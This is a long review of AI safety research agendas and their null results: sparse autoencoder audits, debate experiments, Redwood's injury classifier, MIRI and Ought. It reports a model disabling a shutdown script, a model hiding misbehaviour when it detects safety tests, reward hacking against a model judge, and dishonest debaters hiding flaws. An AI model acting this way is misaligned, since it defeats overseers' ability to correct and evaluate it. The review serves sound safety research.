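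Researchers have continued to use autoencoders in methods for auditing models. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, gives an AI auditor a tool that lists the features active on 50 prompts, after another model has removed the uninformative features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a fixed set of features that auditors could use to compare many models. These projects show that people still expect the technique to be useful in audits, which isn't evidence that it works better than a simpler one.

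Some more recent work has challenged the null results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that with a better way of choosing and labelling features, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the benchmark where they had earlier done badly. Part of the original failure was therefore due to an auxiliary assumption, that the testers' way of picking features was good enough. However, the new procedure is supervised, so it loses some of the advantage of a technique meant to work without labels. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also claims success on unlearning, where Farrell's team had been disappointed, with a variant that fixes a feature's value only under certain conditions.

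The clearest positive result comes from formal mathematics. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tries to match theorems written in one proof language with the same theorems in another by comparing the features active on each statement, with more weight on rare features. This method beat every baseline at every layer and autoencoder size tested when matching Lean 4 statements to two other languages. Random features with the same weighting did worse than the raw activations on every task, so the learned features matter in this case.

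The weighting also matters. Without it, sparse features lost to the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and won the other three by tiny margins. A team that stopped there would have reported another null result and been wrong about what sparse autoencoders can do. But matching theorems is a different task from catching a deceptive model, so this success supports the general claim that the features carry information more strongly than the claim that safety teams should rely on them.

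Other recent evidence favours the sceptics. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave alike without having learned the same features. In one comparison, a measure of how well the language model works with reconstructed activations rose only from 0.972 to 0.977 with ten times as much training data. If two equally good autoencoders give different lists of the concepts in a model, an auditor can't treat either list as complete. Such a list may still be a good source of ideas to test in other ways, which is roughly the role Nanda and Marks both gave it.

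### The turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. Over the previous year, the team had stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task on current models that can serve as a proxy, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they set a time limit beforehand, often two weeks. If by then they haven't found an objective task on which to confirm their insight, they are advised to move on or to extend the limit at most once. Anthropic's "Core views" had no such stopping rule. Some critics object that breakthroughs can't be planned this way.

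The team's new work included studying what a model learns in fine-tuning, models that researchers had trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. In one project, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

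The null results on sparse autoencoders were only part of the reason for the change. Google DeepMind also cited disappointment with the wider reverse-engineering programme, including its own, and the arrival of models that behave in more interesting ways. It thought the best argument for the new approach was that it seemed to be working. Its most prominent example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on a set of safety tests, largely because it detected that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the best direction, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

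The team credited the practical tests much more heavily for its narrower decision to give autoencoders less priority. It said it would have struggled to reach that conclusion with any confidence without them. The team hasn't abandoned the technique, and it released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of sparse autoencoders, in the same month as the announcement.

This is one of the better cases for the defence, because a group that had invested heavily in a technique saw it fail and changed its plans. But the informative part was a fairly small set of comparisons near the end. For months before that, the team had been building better autoencoders and measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations. Nanda said he didn't think he had learned that much in the first half of 2024, and the team later judged that it would have progressed much faster if it had tried practical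 tasks from the start. Linear probes and datasets of harmful prompts were already available then. Most of the effort went into developing the technique, but the team decided whether to continue based on tests that took less work.

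## Experiments on debate between AI systems

Sparse autoencoders looked promising until researchers compared them with good baselines. Debate, another safety technique, produced null results in two early experiments but did better in later ones. Anyone who had treated the early results as final would have given up too soon.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Training rewards each system for winning, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people can't check directly.

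*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a long piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, the second disputes a single step that calls a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of that library is installed. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the software. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in an idealised model where both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether debate helps real judges.

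### Two null results

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a very simple version of debate, with people in every role. Fourteen experienced writers read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they wrote a short argument for one of two answers, right or wrong, and chose one to three extracts to support it. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had argued for.

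The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw the story alone in some rounds, the story and both sides' extracts in others, and the story, extracts and arguments in the rest. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the team's tests for a tempting distractor. On these, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the extracts added, and 71.7 per cent with both the extracts and the arguments. On the other questions, judges also did best with the extracts but no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

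Parrish's team wrote that the study was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate, and suggested that the arguments might have failed because neither side had replied to the other. About a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them, but these workers were no less accurate than the rest. The time limit didn't seem to be the cause either, since pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same results.

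In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether adding replies to existing arguments would help judges. They paid writers to attack the arguments, hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments, 72.8 per cent after the opening arguments and 72.2 per cent after the replies. When the team changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, final accuracy was 66.7 per cent without arguments and 64.7 per cent with them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

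The team also checked whether the writers had simply done a bad job. Raters gave the arguments and replies an average of more than 7 out of 10, and found that 85 to 90 per cent of the replies did answer the opposing argument. This time the team drew a firmer conclusion, that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

These studies resemble the weak test in the earlier calculations, which usually fails to detect a technique that works. Two null results from that test lower a prior of 30 per cent to about 21 per cent if they are independent. At the payoffs used earlier, continuing is worthwhile above 20 per cent, so a small difference in a funder's prior would have determined whether they should have continued. But the two studies shared questions, arguments and a format in which judges could look at the story, so the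 second null result should have counted for less than the first.

The null result was that the prose around the extracts didn't help judges, which is a narrower finding than "debate doesn't help". The extracts did help, and because they came from writers on opposite sides, judges who saw only extracts were already getting part of a debate.

### Judges who could not see the story

In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could not read the story. In each session, they had to rely on two debaters, who could reveal a limited number of short quotations from it. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but they received a small penalty for every extra round.

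The comparison was also different. In *consultancy*, the judge talks to a single expert, who has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. It represents a bad case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound truthful to people who can't check. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same comparison with language models as the debaters, and also measured judges who had no expert to help them. These were the percentages of correct answers:

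| Study | Debaters | Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | models | people | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | models | models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Michael's team dropped the assumption that the task was suitable, since a judge who can search the story has less need of debaters, and a future overseer may have nothing comparable to search. But the team also changed the debaters, the length of the exchange, the judge's role and the baseline. Consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than a set of extracts from both sides, because half of the consultants argue for a false answer and nobody contradicts them. The later success therefore doesn't overturn Parrish's null result, which concerned a different question. The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't perfectly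 controlled either, since the team added consultancy only in June, four months after it began collecting debates.

Michael and colleagues also had a null result when GPT-4 played the experts, with debate doing no better than consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might be too poor at arguing and deceiving, or that they hadn't worked hard enough on its instructions. Khan's team then put more effort into making the model persuasive. They used a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model judged most persuasive.

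The analysis of mistakes in the human debates was perhaps more useful than the headline figures. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues inferred that greater skill should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, and Khan's experiments showed both effects. In Lakatos's terms this was progressive, because the explanation of past errors predicted something new.

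Parrish's own guess, that debate needs several turns, has found less support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. It also compares one-turn debate with "double consultancy". In both, the judge reads one argument from each side, but in double consultancy the models have trained as lone advocates. Judges were more accurate when the models had trained to win debates. Replies may still matter in other settings, but the lack of them doesn't seem to explain the 2022 result.

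All of this work used reading comprehension, where the judge lacks information but not necessarily ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) went beyond this setting by adding mathematics, coding, logic and problems that include images, with weaker models as judges. Debate was more accurate than consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. For many purposes, the more relevant comparison is with a judge who answers the question alone, and whether debate improved on that depended on the task.

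### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently moved from testing whether debate works to testing when it works. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reports that on code, logic and mathematics, debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. The pairs that cleared the threshold included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. A null result with a judge below the threshold would be weak evidence about whether debate helps a better judge.

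Model judges may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. If the researchers had used only models, as many debate experiments now do, they might have reported that debate fails.

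Training is a harder test than judging finished debates, because a system under training can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early, then fell. With debate training, accuracy rose along with the reward. The team could measure accuracy because it knew the correct answers, which it wouldn't in the cases debate is meant for.

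*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* contains a more useful null result than most. The experiments improved debaters without retraining them, by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Choosing among ten raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, and extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. But improving both debaters helped about as much as improving only the one that proposes answers and leaving its critic fixed. Most of the benefit in these settings therefore came from having a critic, not from improving it. Because the rest of the method worked, a bug or an unsuitable task is a less likely explanation for the null result, which also suggests that debate could use less compute by leaving the critic fixed.

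*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts the early null results and credits later successes to more persuasive debaters, but argues that judging persuasion demands too much of a weak judge. It proposes that the two systems cooperate instead of competing, and reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can check.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

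A more instructive failure came before any of these experiments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates in which people took the place of AI systems and argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The researchers kept running into problems, most of which they fixed. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state separate claims and continue with one that was in dispute. When dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, the researchers let the opponent cross-examine the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

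They could not repair the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which works like this:

1. A dishonest debater has to defend an answer that both debaters know is false.
2. She breaks her case into a great many plausible steps that together imply the answer. At least one must be wrong, but even she doesn't know which.
3. The honest debater can't find the error either. He can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
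4. The judge checks a few steps, which are almost certainly correct.
5. The judge can't dismiss all long arguments, because honest debaters sometimes need them too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that there is an error somewhere.

If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 1 per cent of the time. A judge with enough time to check most of the steps doesn't need a debate.

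Arguments like this are alarmingly easy to construct. To defend a false claim $F$, pick some statement $A$ that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, then assert

$$A\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F$$

If $A$ is false, the first assertion is wrong and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. If $A$ is true, only the second is wrong. Either way, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Repeating this for each assertion with a new statement gives four assertions, still with one error, and after ten rounds there are 1,024.

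In another example, a quick test can prove that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factors below some value and none above it. To show which claim is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and some numbers are so hard to factor that modern encryption relies on the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this argument, but for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct versions that didn't look suspicious.

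The evidence consisted of worked examples and did not include a figure for how often judges were fooled. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said that nobody had done this systematically. Irving and others had also foreseen the general difficulty years earlier, but the human debates showed that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language.

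Still, this result taught researchers far more than if they had learned only that judges did no better with debate. They learned which assumption had failed. The 2018 proof gave debaters unlimited computing power, but real debaters can't search a huge argument for one mistake, and more practice or better-paid judges would not help. Researchers could also predict that debate should still work on arguments short enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn them.

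Barnes and Christiano therefore gave up the hope that debate could check every answer supported by an understandable argument, however long. They proposed either finding a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws or finding other grounds for trusting what models learn from data. They also thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would now be more useful than further human debates. In an April 2021 interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained how debate might be combined with *imitative generalization*, a technique aimed at knowledge that a model has picked up from patterns in data.

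### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists began looking for a suitable class of arguments. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol that avoids hidden flaws by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This is safe but often impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI may reach an answer in a few steps whose human-readable version is far too long to produce.

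The same three researchers, later joined by others, then designed *prover-estimator debate*, which keeps the step-by-step search but gives the two sides different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and splits her case into $q$ subclaims. The *estimator* only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim for up to $d$ more rounds, until a person can judge what is left. If the prover correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, she gains an amount that depends on the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

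Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover must then name a probability that is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimator is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator will be off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

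The theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*, there is an honest strategy that earns her at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator who needs only moderately more computation than she does and holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{her answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

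where $\eta$ is a margin that more computation makes smaller. A prover who often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could. Developers could even tell from her average reward whether training had worked, which is close to a built-in stopping rule.

The number $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim has at most a small probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. For a proof with $q$ steps that fails if any step fails, $\rho$ is as large as $q$, and the protocol loses its advantage over picking steps at random.

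The guarantee requires a stable argument. If an honest prover has only a fragile one, the protocol rejects it, because it still can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. This errs on the side of safety, but the problem that Barnes and Christiano found remains for such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs and use the protocol for less exact evidence.

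Several other assumptions could fail in practice. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and it treats the final human judgement as correct. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The estimator's computation also grows with $q\cdot2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. This growth is a drawback because the protocol helps most when an argument rests on many subclaims and depends little on any one of them.

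An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof. The three researchers who joined later found and corrected it. The first full experiment with language models was also discouraging. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used the protocol to train models on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They had matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives. If they are right about the cause, the next designer knows to check the rewards before blaming the size of the model.

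### What a diagnosis is worth

Made-up numbers can illustrate the value of knowing why a technique failed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that debate can be rescued, and that if it can, exactly one of five equally promising repairs would work. Without a diagnosis, the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and, at the payoffs used earlier, loses 0.50 on average. Even after four repairs have failed, the last has only a 17 per cent chance, which is below the 20 per cent needed to justify trying it, so a funder should stop. If someone has shown which repair is relevant, debate is no more likely to be rescuable, but trying that repair has a 50 per cent chance of success and gains 1.50 on average, which changes the default decision from stopping to continuing.

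Parrish's null results didn't show why debate had failed to help. Possible explanations included too few turns, judges who could see the story, unhelpful baselines, unskilled debaters, and debate itself not working. Researchers could therefore cite the results as a reason to abandon debate, or blame the set-up and continue. Those who continued were largely vindicated, but the null results hadn't given them a reason to continue. Barnes and Christiano's failure was in some ways worse news, but theorists learned from it what a better protocol had to do, and five years later there was a protocol that did part of it.

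This diagnosis could be wrong, and it has had surprisingly little testing. The successful reading experiments barely test it, because a well-chosen quotation can often settle a question about a story, which leaves a dishonest debater little room to hide a flaw in a long argument. The cause of the 2022 null results is also still uncertain. Michael's team changed so much at once that its success couldn't show which change had mattered. Rerunning Parrish's study with the same questions and arguments, but without letting the judges see the story, would have tested one explanation by itself, and the most expensive part, the writing, was already done.

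## What research organisations did after their projects failed

Admitting failure is harder for an organisation than for a theorist, who can start on a new proof the day after finding an error in the old one. An organisation has staff, funders and a public explanation of why its project matters. Redwood Research, MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide reasoning into small steps, each got disappointing results from a central project and later moved to other work. Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the organisations themselves.

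### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood's project, which Paul Christiano proposed, started in August 2021 and used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence caused or worsened an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. The team wanted a failure that ordinary contractors could recognise, although the contractors still had to ask about vampires and the Terminator. (Damage to skeletons and robots didn't count.)

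Before it had results, the team set a first goal of building a classifier so reliable that nobody could find a story opening on which the system had a noticeable chance of describing an injury. The team hadn't decided how many nines of reliability this meant, but it wanted enough that reaching them would take something new. It didn't say what it would conclude about adversarial training if it missed the goal.

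Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe three rounds of attacks. Contractors first wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to slip injuries past the classifier. GPT-3 then paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team retrained the classifier on the new examples as it went along. In the conference version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported these results:

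| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes a contractor needed to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes needed without the tool | 20 | 44 |

Almost all of the system's reliability on ordinary stories came from a strict threshold. The system rejected at least half of the sentences it generated, and raters still liked its output about as much as unfiltered text. The classifier missed so few injuries before any adversarial training that a sample of 100,033 snippets could hardly have shown an improvement. If adversarial training had halved the true miss rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

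Doubling an attacker's time is a real gain, but it is small compared with the original target. One reader of the first announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and asked whether the project had worked. A team member replied that they had made some real progress but had hoped for more. He or she guessed that finding a clear-cut failure without the tool would take at least several hours. Later, a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to let the sentence through.

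In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its first announcement had been too positive, and it added a note to that announcement saying so. The early version of the paper had credited the attack tool with a tenfold speed-up, based on an informal experiment. The speed-up was less than twofold in the later measurements shown in the table.

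The team also said that it had not "successfully demonstrated a negative result", because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. In a follow-up check with an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent, the classifier judged more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted snippets set aside for validation to be harmless, although most of them contained injuries. It had not learned to recognise the kind of example it was trained on. The project therefore provides little evidence about what adversarial training does when the training works, and its result should be classed as inconclusive.

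Redwood Research drew three main lessons for its next attempt:

- **Use blatant failures.** The team had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier saw few examples like the exploding eyes.
- **Retrain more often.** The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool. Contractors could repeat the same tricks, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of an attack instead of the injury.
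- **Choose failures that require competence.** A small model can let an injury through because it hasn't understood the sentence. An early version passed a story in which a parent drops a baby while running. The catastrophes that worry the team most, such as an AI hacking its own data centre, require a capable system.

The team published these lessons only after the result, but it already partly knew the third. In September 2021 it had written that it cared about systems that do harm intentionally, and that it was unsure how to count harm the model didn't understand. A year of work made this problem more concrete, but thinking carefully about the task at the start might have clarified much of it for less money.

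Redwood kept working on adversarial training, which it still called one of the most promising routes to preventing rare disasters, but moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. When a reader asked why it wasn't fixing the original project, the team answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch and that it could learn faster from toy problems. After several months of slower progress than it wanted, it stopped that work too. An academic adviser to the project later said that the team should have begun with the simplest version and could have decided to stop within a month or two. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of its own late practical tests.

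Redwood next concentrated on interpretability, then on *AI control*, which assumes that a model may be trying to sabotage its developers and looks for ways to get useful work from it safely. Control makes sense for researchers who have learned not to count on training to make a model reliable. But a lot happened between the injury classifier and the work on control, so the classifier project probably wasn't the source of the idea.

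The effect on funding and staff is also hard to isolate. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $10 million in 2021 and another $10 million in 2022, and roughly a third of the organisation's total funding went to a shared office. Its research staff peaked at 15 and had fallen to 10 by March 2023. Critics linked the departures to abrupt changes of direction. Redwood also never received $6.6 million granted by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked researchers for alternatives to adversarial training, though its stated reasons concerned the method in general.

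The same critics thought the failure should not have surprised anyone. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers. On a standard benchmark, the best classifiers still got fewer than half the images right after an attacker had made barely visible changes. Redwood took on a harder problem, since its attackers could write anything. The critics thought a better search of the literature could have saved considerable time and money, or at least given the team a new idea to try.

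The adviser disagreed about the choice of problem. He said people had told him that many of his own most successful projects would fail, and that after any ambitious failure somebody can explain why it was obvious. He blamed the execution, including several weeks the team had spent stuck on a difficulty already known in the literature. His argument is a good defence of long shots, but it relies on their chance of success and doesn't show that this failure was informative. Specialists already expected the failure, and people who had expected success could reasonably blame the training.

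### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI's failure is harder to examine because MIRI kept most of the work private. In 2017 it began a new line of research, and in 2018 it explained that it wanted new foundations for building AI, as an alternative to how developers train neural networks, so that people could understand a system's reasoning from the outset. It said it would keep its results private by default, partly to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI sooner.

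In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that progress on its main research had been slower than it had hoped. Its senior researchers had become too pessimistic about this work to keep it as the main focus, so MIRI scaled it back and looked for other approaches. As far as the public record shows, MIRI hadn't said beforehand how little progress would lead it to stop.

The admission was candid and changed what MIRI's staff worked on, but outsiders learned little from it beyond the fact that a team had tried for three years and failed. They couldn't tell which ideas had failed, whether those ideas shared a flaw, or whether someone with different skills might have rescued one. A public record, which was Lakatos's condition for persisting with a struggling programme, would have helped here too. MIRI's published failures on the shutdown problem in 2015 gave later researchers specific faults to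 work on, whereas the private programme mainly gave them a reason to be pessimistic.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without one. The failed research was only part of the background to this change. AI advanced quickly in the three years between the failure and the announcement, and in 2023 politicians and the public became much more willing to discuss its dangers. The change is therefore weak evidence that the research failure alone persuaded MIRI to campaign for a halt.

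By then, an opponent of a pause had already used MIRI's record to argue for the opposite policy. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments.
2. MIRI led the theoretical work, and it failed. Other theory-first programmes had also turned out to be mostly irrelevant to modern neural networks.
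3. Once researchers had large language models, they made progress, for example by using human feedback to turn unruly models into helpful assistants.
4. A pause would therefore bring back the earlier conditions, and plausible but false theories would harden into orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

This argument's history is partly right, but its comparison with a pause is imperfect. Researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas researchers in a pause that began in 2023 would still have had GPT-4. The argument's claim that MIRI admitted its efforts had "utterly failed" is also stronger than what MIRI wrote in 2020 about the research it had begun in 2017.

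A commenter objected that MIRI's failure was poor evidence against its view of the problem, because MIRI was unlikely to succeed if alignment is as hard as it believes. Even if MIRI is wrong about the difficulty, the commenter argued, its failure doesn't make current methods more likely to work. The commenter also doubted the third step, since training may only teach a model to play a nicer character. The opponent of a pause replied that having a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, which researchers can test.

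Made-up numbers show how both sides could honestly feel that MIRI's failure had confirmed what they thought. Suppose someone gives equal probability to three views, each of which implies a different chance that a programme like MIRI's would fail:

| View | Chance of failure on this view | Probability before | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is too hard for anyone to solve soon | 95% | 33% | 40% |
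| Alignment is solvable, but theory without advanced models gets nowhere | 90% | 33% | 38% |
| Alignment is solvable, and theory alone can make good progress | 50% | 33% | 21% |

The failure makes the third view less likely and the other two more likely, by almost the same proportion. Someone who wants a halt and someone who wants to keep building models can both correctly say that the evidence supports their view. But the odds between those two views have barely changed, and the choice of policy depends on which of them is right. The failure of a programme with full access to advanced models would be more useful. If such a programme had a 95 per cent chance of failing on the first view and a 50 per cent chance on the second, its failure would change the odds from about even to about two to one in favour of the first.

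One participant in the same discussion worried that if people declare that such questions cannot be tested by experiment, they can only campaign against each other, because no new evidence could persuade a third party. He suggested looking for testable versions of the disputed claims, such as whether AI systems show clumsy, detectable deception before they become capable of undetectable deception. Another participant replied that researchers should also be willing to change their minds on less direct evidence when direct evidence is dangerous to collect.

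### Ought

Ought tested whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, each handled by someone who sees only that piece. This assumption, called *factored cognition*, underlies several schemes for supervising powerful AI, including some of Christiano's. If it holds for people, developers might build a trustworthy system from many limited AI workers, each doing something simple enough to check.

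In one experiment, Ought prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. Ought hoped that at least one step in an argument for a false claim would look wrong even without that context.

In January 2020 Ought reported that the method had worked for some arguments. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was brittle even when an argument had only a few steps. The problem was therefore in the individual judgements, and adding more steps would give people more chances to go wrong.

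Ought suggested that larger arguments, other kinds of evidence and better instructions should improve the results. It made these suggestions after seeing the data, and had already stopped this series of experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts and later helped them find and summarise research papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

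Ought had reasons beyond its experimental results for moving to a product. Language models improved greatly in 2020, giving Ought a cheaper alternative to human participants and a chance to build something people would use. Ought also kept its original idea. In 2023 it reported on breaking questions about scientific papers into steps for a language model, inspecting the steps that went wrong, and improving them. Accuracy in describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent, and performance on two other tasks also improved.

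This success supports a narrower claim than the one Ought began with. Developers who could inspect the whole process designed the steps for particular kinds of question, and kept revising them. Ought had originally hoped that isolated workers could handle almost any problem, including ones for which nobody had designed the steps in advance. The fact that Elicit has customers doesn't settle whether factored cognition scales to the hardest problems, since a research assistant may be well worth paying for either way.

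### Agendas that disappear

These three organisations are a small and unusual sample. Arb Research, a consultancy, has tried to track the whole field in a yearly *Shallow review* of technical AI safety, which includes lines of work that "didn't pan out". For the third edition, in 2025, Arb processed a year's worth of alignment papers, forum posts and tweets. It spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

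Research agendas seem to turn over quickly. In the first edition, in 2023, one of the compilers wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he joined the field. He and his co-author also complained that researchers had no shared knowledge of what others had abandoned, or why. This makes it hard to count reliably how many lines of work ended, and harder still to count those that ended because of a failed test.

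Counting the project names that disappear between editions of the review would overstate how many projects ended. The 2023 edition listed a project at Anthropic to make models reason in readable English so that people could supervise the reasoning. The 2025 edition has an entry on monitoring models' written reasoning, with researchers from several organisations. The idea has become more popular under a different name. Staff estimates are also hard to compare. The estimate for work on improving models by adjusting their outputs fell from about 1,000 people in 2023 to more than 500 in 2025, which could reflect a different way of counting as easily as a real decline.

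Some projects clearly ended for reasons that had little to do with their results. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured, and gave it four years to solve the central problems of controlling superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. In 2025 Arb Research could not find a named successor to the team. The project ended before anyone could learn whether its public goal was achievable.

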